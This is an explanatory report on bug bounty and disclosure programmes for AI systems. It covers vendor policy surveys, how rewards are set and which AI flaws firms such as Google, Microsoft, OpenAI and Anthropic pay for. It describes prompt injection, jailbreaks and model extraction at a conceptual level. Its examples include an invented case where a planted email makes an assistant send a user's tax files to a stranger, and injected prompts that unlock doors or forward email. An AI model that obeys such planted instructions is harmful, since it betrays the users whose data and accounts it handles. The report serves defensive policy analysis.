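# Bug Bounties for AI Vulnerabilities: Who Asks for Reports and How Rewards Are Offered

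## What a bug bounty is, and what counts as a vulnerability in an AI system

A bug bounty programme is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. Its published rules list the products the company wants tested and the kinds of flaw it will accept. The outsiders are called security researchers, ethical hackers or bug hunters, and most of their reports earn nothing. Companies that build AI products now run these programmes too, for chatbots, assistants and the underlying models. Bug bounties were developed for ordinary software, but an AI system can go badly wrong without containing a bug in the ordinary sense.

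### One bug, from report to payment

*Leaking the phone number of any Google user*, by brutecat, gives a dated history of a flaw once found in Google's form for recovering a forgotten username. The form took a phone number and a name and revealed whether any account matched both, so anyone who knew a person's name could try numbers until one matched. Google limited the number of guesses from each internet address and used a captcha. But the version of the form for browsers without JavaScript accepted an anti-bot token from the ordinary version, and with that token it seemed to set no limit.

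The missing details came from two other Google products. Looker Studio, a tool for business reports, leaked the target's name, and the forgotten-password page showed the last two digits of the phone number. A server that cost $0.30 an hour could then test about 40,000 numbers a second, enough to find a US number in 20 minutes and a Dutch one in 15 seconds.

The researcher sent Google a report on 14 April 2025, and Google triaged it the next day. Triage is the first check of a report, to decide whether the flaw is real, new and in scope, and how serious it is. On 15 May a panel awarded $1,337 because it judged the impact high but exploitation unlikely. The researcher appealed the same day, pointing out that the attack needed no preparation and that the victim could not notice it. A week later the panel raised the likelihood of exploitation from low to medium and the total award to $5,000.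 Google had temporary protections in place by then. It finished retiring the form on 6 June and agreed to publication on 9 June, eight weeks after the report.

That history does not mention the check for duplicates, the step at which many researchers miss out on a reward. HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide*, for people who report through its platform, limits rewards to flaws that are reproducible and previously unknown, so a second person who finds the same flaw a day later earns nothing. HackerOne's *Report States* extends the "duplicate" label to separate reports that a single fix would resolve. *Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) compares the arrangement to a tournament. In its records of more than 480,000 submissions to Bugcrowd, a rival platform, from 2012 to mid-2021, only 18.5% of the submissions to paying programmes earned any money.

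The other judgement that affects the reward is how severe the bug is. Many firms use a standard formula. Under GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, staff calculate a score using CVSS, the common numerical scale for security flaws, before they pass a valid report to the engineers. Google's panel weighed impact against likelihood, and one step on the likelihood scale changed the reward by $3,663. So people could disagree about the reward even for an ordinary bug with an agreed cause and a working demonstration.

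The firm can fix a flaw before a criminal exploits it, and it pays for results instead of hours. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, cite earlier research that bounties often cost less than internal security work, but staff must read every mistaken or repeated report. The researcher gets money, public credit and often safe harbour, which is a firm's promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith within the rules. The money is spread very unevenly. Zrahia and colleagues found that 17.5% of the 31,754 people who submitted anything in the Bugcrowd data ever received a payment, and the top 100 received 44% of the total.

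### Programmes with and without pay

Most of the sequence is the same without a reward. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, goes from discovery through reporting and validation to remediation, with no payment step. A firm can offer this process alone through a vulnerability disclosure programme, which provides a published channel and rules for reporting flaws but no payment. A bare security contact is simpler, consisting of an email address with perhaps a few lines of text. Piao and colleagues examined the policies of 264 AI vendors (companies whose products have substantial AI capabilities) and classified a policy as a bounty if it offered money, or as a disclosure programme if it described scope and rules without offering money.

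The differences matter to the researcher who finds a bug. If Google had run a disclosure programme instead of a bounty, the same report might have earned only thanks and some legal protection. If it had published only a contact address, the researcher would not have known what testing the firm allowed or when anyone would reply.

Government advice puts the rules for reporting first and treats payment as optional. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written by the US cybersecurity agency with American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, tells suppliers to publish a policy and to put contact details in a security.txt file, a small standard file on the firm's website. It suggests acknowledging reports within two or three business days. It mentions bounties near the end, as something to consider. A project can also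 take reports without paying bounties. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, ended their bounty on 1 February 2026 after a wave of junk submissions, and in March went back to taking reports through HackerOne, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

A bounty may be public, open to anyone, or private, open only to invited or accepted researchers. HackerOne's *Private vs. Public Programs* says that every programme on the platform starts out private, and warns that reports can rise five- to tenfold when one goes public. Cisco, the network-equipment maker, keeps most of its bounties private. In the Bugcrowd data, private programmes had a higher share of new discoveries and fewer duplicates and rejections, though some of that gap must come from whom firms choose to invite. Private programmes also became less active over time. When 86 of them went public, Zrahia and colleagues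 found that submissions rose sharply and soon fell back, but the programmes remained more active than before.

Some firms run public and invitation-only programmes at the same time. The code-hosting company GitHub (2026) has set up a permanent invitation-only tier alongside its public programme, with faster replies and $30,000 or more for a critical flaw. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, links the change to the volume of AI-generated reports.

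HackerOne and Bugcrowd are platforms that connect firms with researchers. They host the rules and the submission form, advise firms on how much to pay, match researchers to programmes and, for clients who want it, do the first round of triage. They also score researchers on their reports. According to HackerOne, a resolved report on its platform adds seven points to a researcher's reputation, while one with no valid, reproducible issue subtracts five and spam subtracts ten. The points give researchers a reason to think before submitting. Large firms often run their own programme without a platform.

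### Attacks on AI systems

AI bug bounty programmes have their own terms for what researchers find, such as prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them. For example, a cook could hide a line in an online recipe telling any AI that reads it to answer in rhyme. A visitor who asks an assistant to summarise the recipe would then get a poem without having asked for one.

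Usage is looser than that definition suggests. Cisco's summary of a taxonomy of attacks on AI by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists "direct" prompt injection beside the indirect kind. Direct injection comes from the person typing, so it overlaps with jailbreaks. The narrower meaning is more useful for a bounty because it separates an outsider's attack on a user from a user's own attempts to get round the rules.

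A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should block. Suppose a bookshop's chatbot must never reveal the end of a novel, but does so when a customer asks it to play a librarian reading the last page aloud. That request may work for one novel and fail for others. If the shop has a list of fifty protected endings and the same request reveals them all, it is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a whole set of forbidden questions.

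Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its answers, or copying its behaviour through queries. A student could send thousands of fruit photographs to a paid image-labelling service, keep the labels, and train an imitation on them. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes a similar case in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. An attacker with enough examples and their scores from a product of the security firm Proofpoint could build a copycat model. The remedy was to give out less information with each answer.

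### Two cases

These names describe techniques, and the technique alone doesn't show what kind of flaw a researcher has found. Two invented cases illustrate this.

In one case, a woman asks her AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. A message from a stranger contains an instruction for the assistant to find her tax files and send them to a given address. The assistant has permission to read her files and send email, and it follows the instruction. In another case, a man with an ordinary account spends an evening rewording a question until a chatbot gives him an answer its maker had trained it not to give.

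A security flaw lets someone read, change or disable what they have no right to, whatever the technique. The email case qualifies because a stranger gets someone's tax files, as could happen in a breach without AI. The rhyming recipe used the same technique but breached nobody's rights, so it is not a security flaw in this sense. Piao and colleagues explain the reasoning by comparing AI cases to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone slips database commands into a website's input. They argue that if sensitive data leaks, the firm has a vulnerability whether the attacker's text went to a database or to a language model. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty* likewise advises clients to put prompt injections that expose private data in their higher reward bands.

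The chatbot case is a model-behaviour flaw, meaning that the fault lies in what the model says or does and involves no breach of access rights. The man used his own login and saw only his own conversation, so no one else's account was compromised. Any harm would come from what he does afterwards. An engineer could not trace the answer to a faulty line of code, because it came from patterns the model learned from data.

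Whether a forbidden answer counts as a vulnerability depends on the definition. The definition behind the public catalogue, as Cattell and colleagues quote it, requires harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component, which a forbidden answer may not cause. They propose the broader term "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits. Piao and colleagues sceptically compare AI to a spell-checker, which nobody expects to stop correcting the spelling in abusive text. On that reading, the expectation that the product will prevent harm is new with AI. But chatbot makers have partly accepted that expectation by building safeguards, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has extended its bug bounty to cover its safeguards.

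Some cases are hard to classify. HackerOne, which similarly separates "AI security" from "AI safety", counts the leak of a chatbot's hidden instructions as security, even though the lowest severity level in its sample table includes leaks that reveal nothing sensitive. Model extraction is also hard to classify. Recovering secret parameters looks like theft, but the student with the fruit photographs only sent queries that the service was selling answers to.

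### What the usual process takes for granted

Google could handle the phone-number report as it did because the bug was discrete, repeatable, attributable to one product and fixable. People in ordinary software security seldom need to spell out these conditions. All four are harder to meet in AI systems, even in the email case, where the outcome looks conventional.

Bounty programs need discrete bugs so they can pay the first person to find each one and turn away the second. If a thousand wordings get the same forbidden answer out of a chatbot, the firm might have one flaw or a thousand, and the rule about a single fix is little help when nobody knows what the fix would be. HackerOne suggests a fixed payment at each severity level for safety issues because there are many ways to trigger the same one. This settles how much to pay, but not whether two researchers who used different wordings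 found the same flaw.

A triager for conventional software repeats the steps in a report and expects the same result. A language model may answer differently each time, and Cattell and colleagues argue that such models lack clearly separate exploited and unexploited states. They give the example of a spam filter, which everyone expects to miss some messages. A report of one miss is therefore nearly worthless, but a reliable way to evade the filter is valuable. They acknowledge that some failures are unacceptable even once. Vendors also change models without showing users a version number, so the triager may be testing a different system from the one the researcher used.

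The phone-number attack ran through three products, all of which belonged to Google. In the email case, one firm may sell the assistant, another may have trained the model, and a third may run the mailbox, so the seller may not control the part that failed. Piao and colleagues point out that a researcher may not know where to report such a flaw, especially when the seller does not disclose whose model it uses.

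Flaws in AI models also need different fixes from ordinary software bugs. Google stopped the guessing by retiring an old form. For a model, Cattell and colleagues list retraining, changing the architecture or redefining what the model is for, none of which resembles correcting a line of code. The assistant's maker could stop it from sending files to strangers, which would protect the woman's tax records, but the model would be just as likely to follow the next planted instruction. The chatbot has no such permission to remove. Its maker can train it to refuse the wording that worked, but the man can try different wording.

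## How many AI firms ask for reports, and how many pay

In 2025, more than a third of AI vendors gave people nowhere to report a flaw of either kind, according to a study of 264 vendors that Piao and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Some large developers have since changed their policies. The other counts cover far fewer firms.

### Finding the vendors and their policies

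The researchers started from product lists in nine AI-related categories that Gartner, a market-research firm, keeps for corporate buyers. They did not rely on companies' own marketing because many companies call their products AI with little reason. Gartner has a commercial reason to keep its lists complete, and companies it leaves out can ask for a review. Grouping the products by company gave 264 vendors.

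The researchers assigned each vendor to one category based on its most central product. A firm that trains foundation models, the large general models that other products run on, counts as a model provider even if it also sells a coding assistant. The researchers left out consultancies and companies that merely put a chatbot on their website. The sample still includes some companies that few people would call AI companies, such as the travel sites Tripadvisor, Skyscanner and Priceline.

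Piao and colleagues looked for a reporting channel for each vendor in security.txt files, on three bounty platforms (HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr) and on the open web, then checked the vendor's own site. They found none for 96 vendors. Two of those vendors may have shut down, since their websites did not load. The search may have missed a few channels, but a researcher trying to report a bug would probably have missed them too.

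The other 168 vendors had some kind of policy, and sorting these into bounties, disclosure programmes and bare contacts was fairly mechanical. Working out how the policies treat AI took more judgement. Keyword searches and manual reading turned up 48 vendors that mention AI flaws, and the researchers cut the relevant text into 422 passages. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 passages, picked at random, and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

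κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of passages on which the two people agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than they would have by chance, and 1 means they agreed on every passage. Their kappa was 0.816. If they would have agreed on half the passages by chance, this means they actually agreed on about 91 of the 100. One author then labelled the other 322 alone.

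This check supports the findings on how policies treat AI, but it does not cover the sorting into bounties, disclosure programmes and contacts, which the headline shares depend on. That sorting leaves less room for error, because a policy usually either offers money or doesn't.

### From a reporting channel to a published price

The number of vendors shrinks quickly as the question gets more specific.

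| Vendors with… | Number | Share of all 264 |
|---|---|---|
| any public channel for reports | 168 | 64% |
| a bounty | about 105 | 40% |
| a bounty with public reward information covering AI flaws | 33 | 12.5% |

The figure of 105 vendors with bounties is approximate because the paper gives only a percentage. Another 21 vendors (8%) had only a contact address for reports, and about 42 (16%) had a disclosure programme that didn't pay. About a quarter of the 96 vendors without a reporting channel had a public page about their security. The rest, 27% of the whole sample, had neither a channel nor a security page.

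Piao and colleagues compare the 64% with an estimate that 72% of Fortune 100 companies run bounties. The 40% is the more comparable figure, and using it widens the gap from 8 to 32 percentage points. Some gap is unsurprising, because the Fortune 100 are giant companies, while many AI vendors are young firms that put growth ahead of security processes.

The researchers narrowed about 105 bounties to 33 by removing programmes that are private, do not accept reports of AI flaws or offer no money for them. Neither 12.5% nor 40% is a sound estimate of the share of AI firms that pay for such reports.

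Somewhere between 33 and about 105 of the firms would pay for an AI flaw, and the published policies can't narrow that range. The lower figure is the 12.5% of firms where a researcher can look up what an AI flaw might earn, and the higher is the 40% that pay for flaws of some kind. A maker of accounting software whose bounty rules never mention AI, for example, would be counted only in the 40%. It would reward a researcher who reached another customer's invoices through a faulty login page. If she got the same invoices by planting instructions in a document that the product's AI assistant reads, the firm might well pay her too, since the damage is the same, but she couldn't know that in advance.

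Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, is an example of this uncertainty. Its policy does not mention AI flaws, yet the company has patched one that let an attacker use prompt injection to run code of their choice. Piao and colleagues take this as evidence that firms may accept reports of AI flaws under general rules, but the patch does not show that Cursor paid anyone.

The figures above cover flaws in general or AI flaws in general. Far fewer vendors, only 5% or about 13, accept reports about content safety, meaning problems such as discrimination, toxic output and misinformation. Yet these problems made up 41% of the incidents that Piao and colleagues took from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and matched to vendors in their sample. The database relies heavily on news outlets, which are more likely to report a chatbot's offensive answer than a security hole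 that someone fixed quietly. The true mismatch is probably smaller, but only a very large bias could explain all of it.

The sample could also make the shares look too low or too high. The researchers identified ten private programmes but could not read their scope, and other private programmes leave no public trace. Since every programme on HackerOne starts out private, some of the 96 vendors with no visible channel may be paying invited security researchers, which would put the real share of bounties above 40%. However, Gartner's lists favour established products and mostly omit small firms that build simple applications on someone else's model. A preliminary look by Piao and colleagues suggests that such firms have not yet written AI into their policies, so a count of every company that sells an AI product would probably produce lower shares at each step.

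### Who invites reports about AI

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles, with 46 proactive, 115 silent and 103 restrictive.

Proactive vendors at least tell researchers where to send AI reports. Nine of them actively encourage such reports: Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Priceline, Mozilla, Atlassian and Skyscanner. Most of the nine describe the AI flaws they want reported instead of just naming them, and five have a separate channel for AI reports. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple, Adobe and Nvidia, add AI products or AI flaws to an existing list with little explanation. A typical entry just says "LLM related attacks".

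The other eight proactive vendors generally do not treat AI problems as security flaws. They accept reports of them through a separate, unpaid channel, such as a safety email address or an in-app form. The profiles can become outdated quickly. OpenAI belonged to this group in 2025, but in March 2026 it opened a public bounty for safety and abuse problems in its products, alongside its existing security bounty (OpenAI, 2026).

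It is harder to tell whether vendors that do not mention AI want reports about it. Sixty-six of them publish their own policy or contact. The other 49 use platforms that have added AI flaws to their submission forms, so a researcher can select "prompt injection" from a menu and send the report without knowing whether the firm wants it. Silence about AI does not necessarily mean refusal, since roughly half of these 115 vendors do not clearly name any type of flaw, conventional or otherwise.

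The "restrictive" label is misleading because 96 of the 103 vendors under it have no channel for reporting any kind of vulnerability. Only seven explicitly exclude AI reports. Among them, Tripadvisor makes attacks on its AI systems ineligible, the shopping site Skroutz excludes its chatbot, and the bank Nubank describes its exclusion as temporary. The paper counts 48 vendors that mention AI, but its 46 proactive vendors and the seven that exclude AI add up to 53. The share that mentions AI is therefore 18% or 20%, depending on which count is right.

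Policies vary widely by type of product. Among model providers, 48% mention AI in their policies and only 8% have no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data-science and machine-learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers find these platforms harder to reach than a chatbot on the open internet. That is plausible, but a flaw in one could still be serious because companies load their customers' data into them.

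The researchers checked archived web pages and bounty platforms' change logs to find out when policies first mentioned AI. The earliest mention they found was from December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its program. The next was a note from Asana, which makes project-management software, accepting reports of prompt injection. The paper dates this note to both March and June 2020. Both dates are somewhat doubtful because they fall more than two years before ChatGPT made such attacks a common topic.

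Only three vendors made AI-related changes to their rules in 2021 and 2022. Seven did so in 2023 and at least 20 in 2024, 13 of which explicitly added AI flaws to what they accept. Between January and August 2025, more than 15 made changes, seven of them for the first time. In total, the researchers counted 205 changes at 46 vendors, or more than four per vendor, so much of the growth came from firms revising rules they already had. Microsoft made the most changes, mainly to how it evaluates and prices AI flaws.

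Some of these additions came long after the research on the attacks. Academics published the first model-extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor said it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for jailbreaks and prompt injection, which became widely known only after ChatGPT's release. Some firms could have accepted model-extraction reports for years under rules about confidential data, but before 2023 researchers had no published assurance that any firm would accept them.

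### Nine leading developers

The few largest developers matter disproportionately because many other companies build on their models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and found that nearly all of them depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares bug bounties at nine developers, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. It lists programmes at five of them. The institute identified no public programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. The comparison is meant to focus on flaws in model behaviour, such as jailbreaks, but the programmes it lists pay for very different things. The table below counts them again by whether they pay for model-behaviour flaws, and uses the developers' own rules to fill gaps in the comparison.

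| Developer | Listed by the Future of Life Institute | Pays for model-behaviour flaws? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private bounties for model safety and security | Yes, for accepted researchers |
| OpenAI | Temporary bounty on biological risks | Yes: jailbreaks for accepted researchers, some harmful agent actions in a public programme |
| Google | Open bounty for AI products | Some abuse issues, but not jailbreaks |
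| Meta | Open bounty for privacy and security flaws in its AI | No |
| xAI | Bounty for conventional security flaws | No |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | None found | None found |

Five of the nine firms have a bounty, but only Anthropic and OpenAI clearly pay for jailbreaks, and both restrict who can take part. It is less clear whether Google pays for them. Its programme covers "abuse issues" in AI products as well as vulnerabilities, but the highest rewards are for rogue actions, where an attacker gets the AI to do something in a victim's account, which would usually be a security flaw. In a policy that Piao and colleagues quote, Google told researchers that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session.

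The entry for OpenAI is the least complete. The Future of Life Institute lists only a bounty for GPT-5.5 that ran from 23 April to 22 June 2026 and had closed by the time the comparison appeared in July. The institute calls it public, but researchers needed an invitation or an accepted application, which makes it private in the usual sense. The entry omits the safety bounty that OpenAI had opened ten weeks before the evidence deadline. It also omits OpenAI's conventional security bounty, even though the only programme listed for xAI is of that kind.

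OpenAI's safety bounty accepts reports of ways an attacker can hijack someone's AI agent, most of which are security flaws. It also covers other harmful actions by an agent if the researcher can show that real harm is plausible. This wider coverage is the main reason the table lists OpenAI as having a public programme for some model-behaviour flaws. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles through occasional private campaigns.

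The Future of Life Institute's entry for Meta is inconsistent. In its summary, the Institute praises Meta because its "bug bounties cover catastrophic risk factors". But its detailed sheet describes the programme as restricted to privacy and security issues, such as extracting a model's training data, and notes no update to it since Meta released its latest model. The sheet is more reliable because it is more specific and cites Meta's rules.

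Anthropic's entry, which lists only private programmes, was already out of date. In May, Anthropic (2026) closed its unpaid disclosure programme and sent everyone reporting a security flaw to its paid bounty. Under the bounty's published rules, Anthropic offers rewards for flaws in its infrastructure and code. The rules exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which researchers can report to a separate email address. A researcher who wants money for a jailbreak still has to apply to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, wait for an invitation and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

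Changes since June have affected existing programmes more than the number of firms that pay. OpenAI raised its payouts in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). GitHub's invitation-only tier, which Hale reported in July, didn't change that number either, and GitHub's public rules show only part of what it now offers.

### Counting products instead of firms

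Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of their 30 agents, or 60%, had a bounty or a disclosure programme. Piao and colleagues found some channel at 64% of vendors, or 56% if bare contact addresses don't count. The two teams counted different things, so their results are close partly by luck.

The agent index counts products, so a company with several agents appears several times. OpenAI has separate entries for ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and a toolkit for building agents. To be included, a product also needed a large public following, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to one of several industry groups or safety agreements. Such companies do only slightly better than a broad sample of vendors, though one would expect a larger difference. The index does not separate paid from unpaid programmes, so it cannot show how many of the 18 offer money.

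Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, for example by pointing out a programme they had missed. Only 23% of the companies responded at all, and four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

SecurityBrief Asia reports that HackerOne's customers added 1,121 AI assets to their programmes in a year, 73% more than the year before. An asset is a single product or system that researchers are allowed to test, so one large customer could account for dozens. The figure suggests that firms with bounties are opening more of their AI products to testing, but it doesn't measure how many firms have started their first bounty programme.

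### Promises to governments

Some of the pressure on firms to accept reports has come from governments, which have mostly relied on promises that carry no penalty if broken. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies agreed, among other things, to set up bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors", or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounties.

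In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. For outside reporting, they gave one point for setting up a bounty, contest or prize and another for adding AI to an existing programme. The average score was 34%. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI got both points, while Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta got one. Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI got none.

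That average somewhat understates how well the companies kept the commitment. The text joins the two options with "or", so a company that did only one kept its promise but got half marks. Google, for example, scored 50% after adding AI to its existing programme. If either option is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept the commitment and eight showed no public evidence of doing so. Half is still a poor result for a public promise, and a bounty is among the easiest promises to prove, since it works only if researchers know about it.

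A company could score zero and still have a bug bounty. Salesforce cited its bounty as evidence that it had kept its word, but Wang and colleagues gave it no point because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Researchers face the same uncertainty when a policy does not mention AI. Apple and Nvidia also scored zero, but a study by Piao and colleagues a few months later counted them among the vendors that listed AI flaws or products. Either the companies changed their rules in the meantime or the two teams read the rules differently.

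It is hard to tell how much the commitments changed. The rise in AI mentions began in the year the companies signed, but that was also the year after ChatGPT's release, when many firms were launching AI products that needed rules. Piao and colleagues found three vendors whose policies refer to the commitments or similar frameworks, all among the nine that actively encourage AI reports. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody set up a way to monitor what the companies did, which makes it difficult to separate new behaviour from what they would have done anyway. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that companies had kept them.

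The European Union has gone further on reporting, but not on payment. Its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is part of a voluntary code that helps developers of general-purpose AI meet their duties under the AI Act. Measure 3.5 commits signatories to monitor the most serious risks from a model after its release. It lists 11 example methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms and bug bounties. Signatories must take the examples into account, but they can choose other methods, so they don't have to pay for reports.

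Bounties are on the list partly because HackerOne, which sells both bounties and disclosure programmes, urged the drafters to include them, as it describes in *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*. Other parts of Measure 3.5 are firmer. With some exceptions for safer models, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They must also not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, which include using the signatory's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. A signatory therefore needs such a procedure, with a limit on how long it can delay publication, even if it never offers a bounty.

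## Which failures firms will pay for

AI vendors accept reports of attacks that reach other people's data through a model, but most refuse reports of jailbreaks, where their policies name these flaws. Piao and colleagues went through the policies of the 48 vendors that mention AI and recorded whether each flaw named there was in or out of scope. They found 140 entries, 94 in scope and 46 out. The table gives eight of the types of flaw.

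| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Data poisoning means tampering with a model's training data, and a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Some of the 48 vendors run unpaid programmes, so a flaw in scope does not always earn money. The counts are small, but they are more reliable than the paper's percentages, which vary between passages. For example, Piao and colleagues give the acceptance rate for hallucinations as 14% in one place and 17% in another.

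Much of the pattern comes from how firms name flaws in their policies. "Data access" describes what an attacker gains, so a firm can accept it without knowing how the attack works. Of the 32 entries that describe a flaw by what the system failed to protect, 29 are in scope. "Prompt injection" describes a technique, which may lead to a stolen tax file or only to harmless output, so firms disagree more about whether to accept it.

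The row for harmful or insecure output probably mixes reports of offensive or dangerous text with reports of insecure software. The software company Glean, for example, accepts reports of "insecure output handling", a fairly conventional bug that normally means passing a model's output to another program without checking it. If the ten acceptances include entries like Glean's, fewer than ten vendors accept reports of offensive or dangerous text.

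### The rules at six large firms

Google pays according to what happens to the victim. In October 2025 it opened a separate bounty for AI products, which its abuse programme had covered until then. To qualify, interaction with a generative AI system must be an integral part of the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists the attacks Google wants reported, including changing a victim's account or data, leaking sensitive information without the user's approval, and copying a model's parameters. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's own examples: an injected prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

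News reports of the launch disagree about prompt injection. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine list it with jailbreaks among the exclusions, while TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists it among the flaws that Google rewards. Google's examples suggest an explanation. Google pays for prompt injections that unlock a door or steal an email, but one that only changes what a model says would earn nothing.

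Google's earlier rules covered borderline cases in more detail. Google (2023) published a table of AI attacks, which was still in the *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* in March 2025. Extracting a chatbot's hidden instructions qualified only if the instructions contained sensitive information, and recovering training examples qualified only if they contained sensitive, non-public information. Model theft qualified only if the attacker recovered the exact architecture or weights (the learned parameters) of a confidential model.

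Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer version of its AI assistant, excludes leaks of hidden instructions, problems with the content of answers, and prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker. Researchers can still report harmful content through the same portal by choosing "AI derived harm" on the form, but they should not expect a bounty. Microsoft refers flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, including Copilot jailbreaks that researchers trace to the underlying model, but OpenAI's public bounties exclude jailbreaks too. For a month in early 2026, Microsoft also ran a bounty for the workplace version of Copilot, open only to participants in a hacking event. It excluded flaws in agents that customers had designed badly.

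Microsoft and Google differ on model extraction. Microsoft rates the theft of a confidential model as critical and gives the example of a working copy made using only the model's answers. Google's older rules excluded such a copy because the attacker had not recovered the model's weights. A report from the student who trained an imitation on labelled fruit photographs might therefore have been valid at Microsoft but not at Google.

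OpenAI covers a wider range of problems in its public safety bounty of March 2026. It pays when an attacker's text hijacks someone's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private information, provided the attack works at least half the time. It also accepts reports of agents taking forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, and of models revealing proprietary information, including information about their reasoning. The bounty also covers account integrity problems, such as ways to evade a ban or get past controls on automated use. Staff can move reports between this programme and the security bounty, so a researcher who submits to the wrong one may still be paid.

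Amazon's position varies by programme. Piao and colleagues quote an Amazon policy that classifies hallucinations and similar problems as matters of "responsible AI usage" with no clear security impact. But CyberScoop reports that Amazon's invitation-only bounty for its Nova models covers both prompt injection and jailbreaking. Meta limits its AI bounty to privacy and security, and xAI excludes model behaviour from its bounty.

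### The two cases under these rules

In the email case from the background section, a stranger's message made a woman's assistant send him her tax files. This resembles Google's example of the stolen email summary, and OpenAI would treat it as a hijacked agent. Microsoft would rate it critical if the attack needed no action from the victim and important if it needed at least a click. The rating could depend on whether asking for a summary of the morning's email counts as an action. Meta's privacy rules would probably cover the case too.

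Someone who jailbreaks a model by rewording a question would earn nothing from any of these firms' public programmes. Google and Microsoft exclude reports about the content of a model's answers, OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, and Meta and xAI do not pay for reports about model behaviour. Anthropic or Amazon might pay, but only if the person had already joined their restricted programmes.

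Firms care much less about the technique than about who is harmed and what they lose, so small changes to the cases would reverse these results. A planted message that only made the assistant answer in rhyme would earn nothing. If the man's wording had made the chatbot show him other customers' conversations, he would have had a security flaw to report. Microsoft, for example, rates the extraction of another user's confidential input as important.

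### Why firms exclude jailbreaks and hallucinations

Piao and colleagues counted the reasons vendors give for excluding AI flaws. Eight vendors cite a lack of demonstrated impact, seven say the behaviour is expected, five say the results do not repeat reliably, four accept a low risk, and two say they cannot patch the problem. Google says a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session.

The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session has a precedent in ordinary software security. Amazon Web Services, in its unpaid disclosure programme, rejects "self-XSS", where people can run a malicious script only against themselves, unless the flaw can also reach another account. But self-XSS harms only the person who runs the script, while someone who gets instructions for making a poison from a chatbot could hurt people who have never used the chatbot. Brown and Jaycox (2024),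 in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, explain Google's policy more cautiously, saying that the effect on users is hard to assess and acknowledging that jailbreaks have real negative effects.

Firms also make exceptions when their own property is at stake. Nine policies accept model extraction and only one rejects it, even though a person who copies a model through ordinary queries stays within their own session. OpenAI pays for answers that reveal its proprietary information, even if only the person who asked sees them. In practice, firms pay when a failure harms their customers or themselves, but a jailbreak may harm other people instead.

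Skyscanner describes some problems as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". This is a good reason to exclude most hallucinations from a bounty, since a report of one wrong answer is worth as little as a report of one message that a spam filter missed.

Hallucinations can also look like security flaws. OpenAI's earlier rules excluded cases where a model makes up secrets or imitates a computer running code. A researcher may believe they have broken into a server when the model has only invented plausible output. Even code that actually runs may be harmless, because ChatGPT runs Python in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the system. OpenAI told researchers who thought they had escaped the sandbox to check the system information first. A version date from 2016 meant they were still inside.

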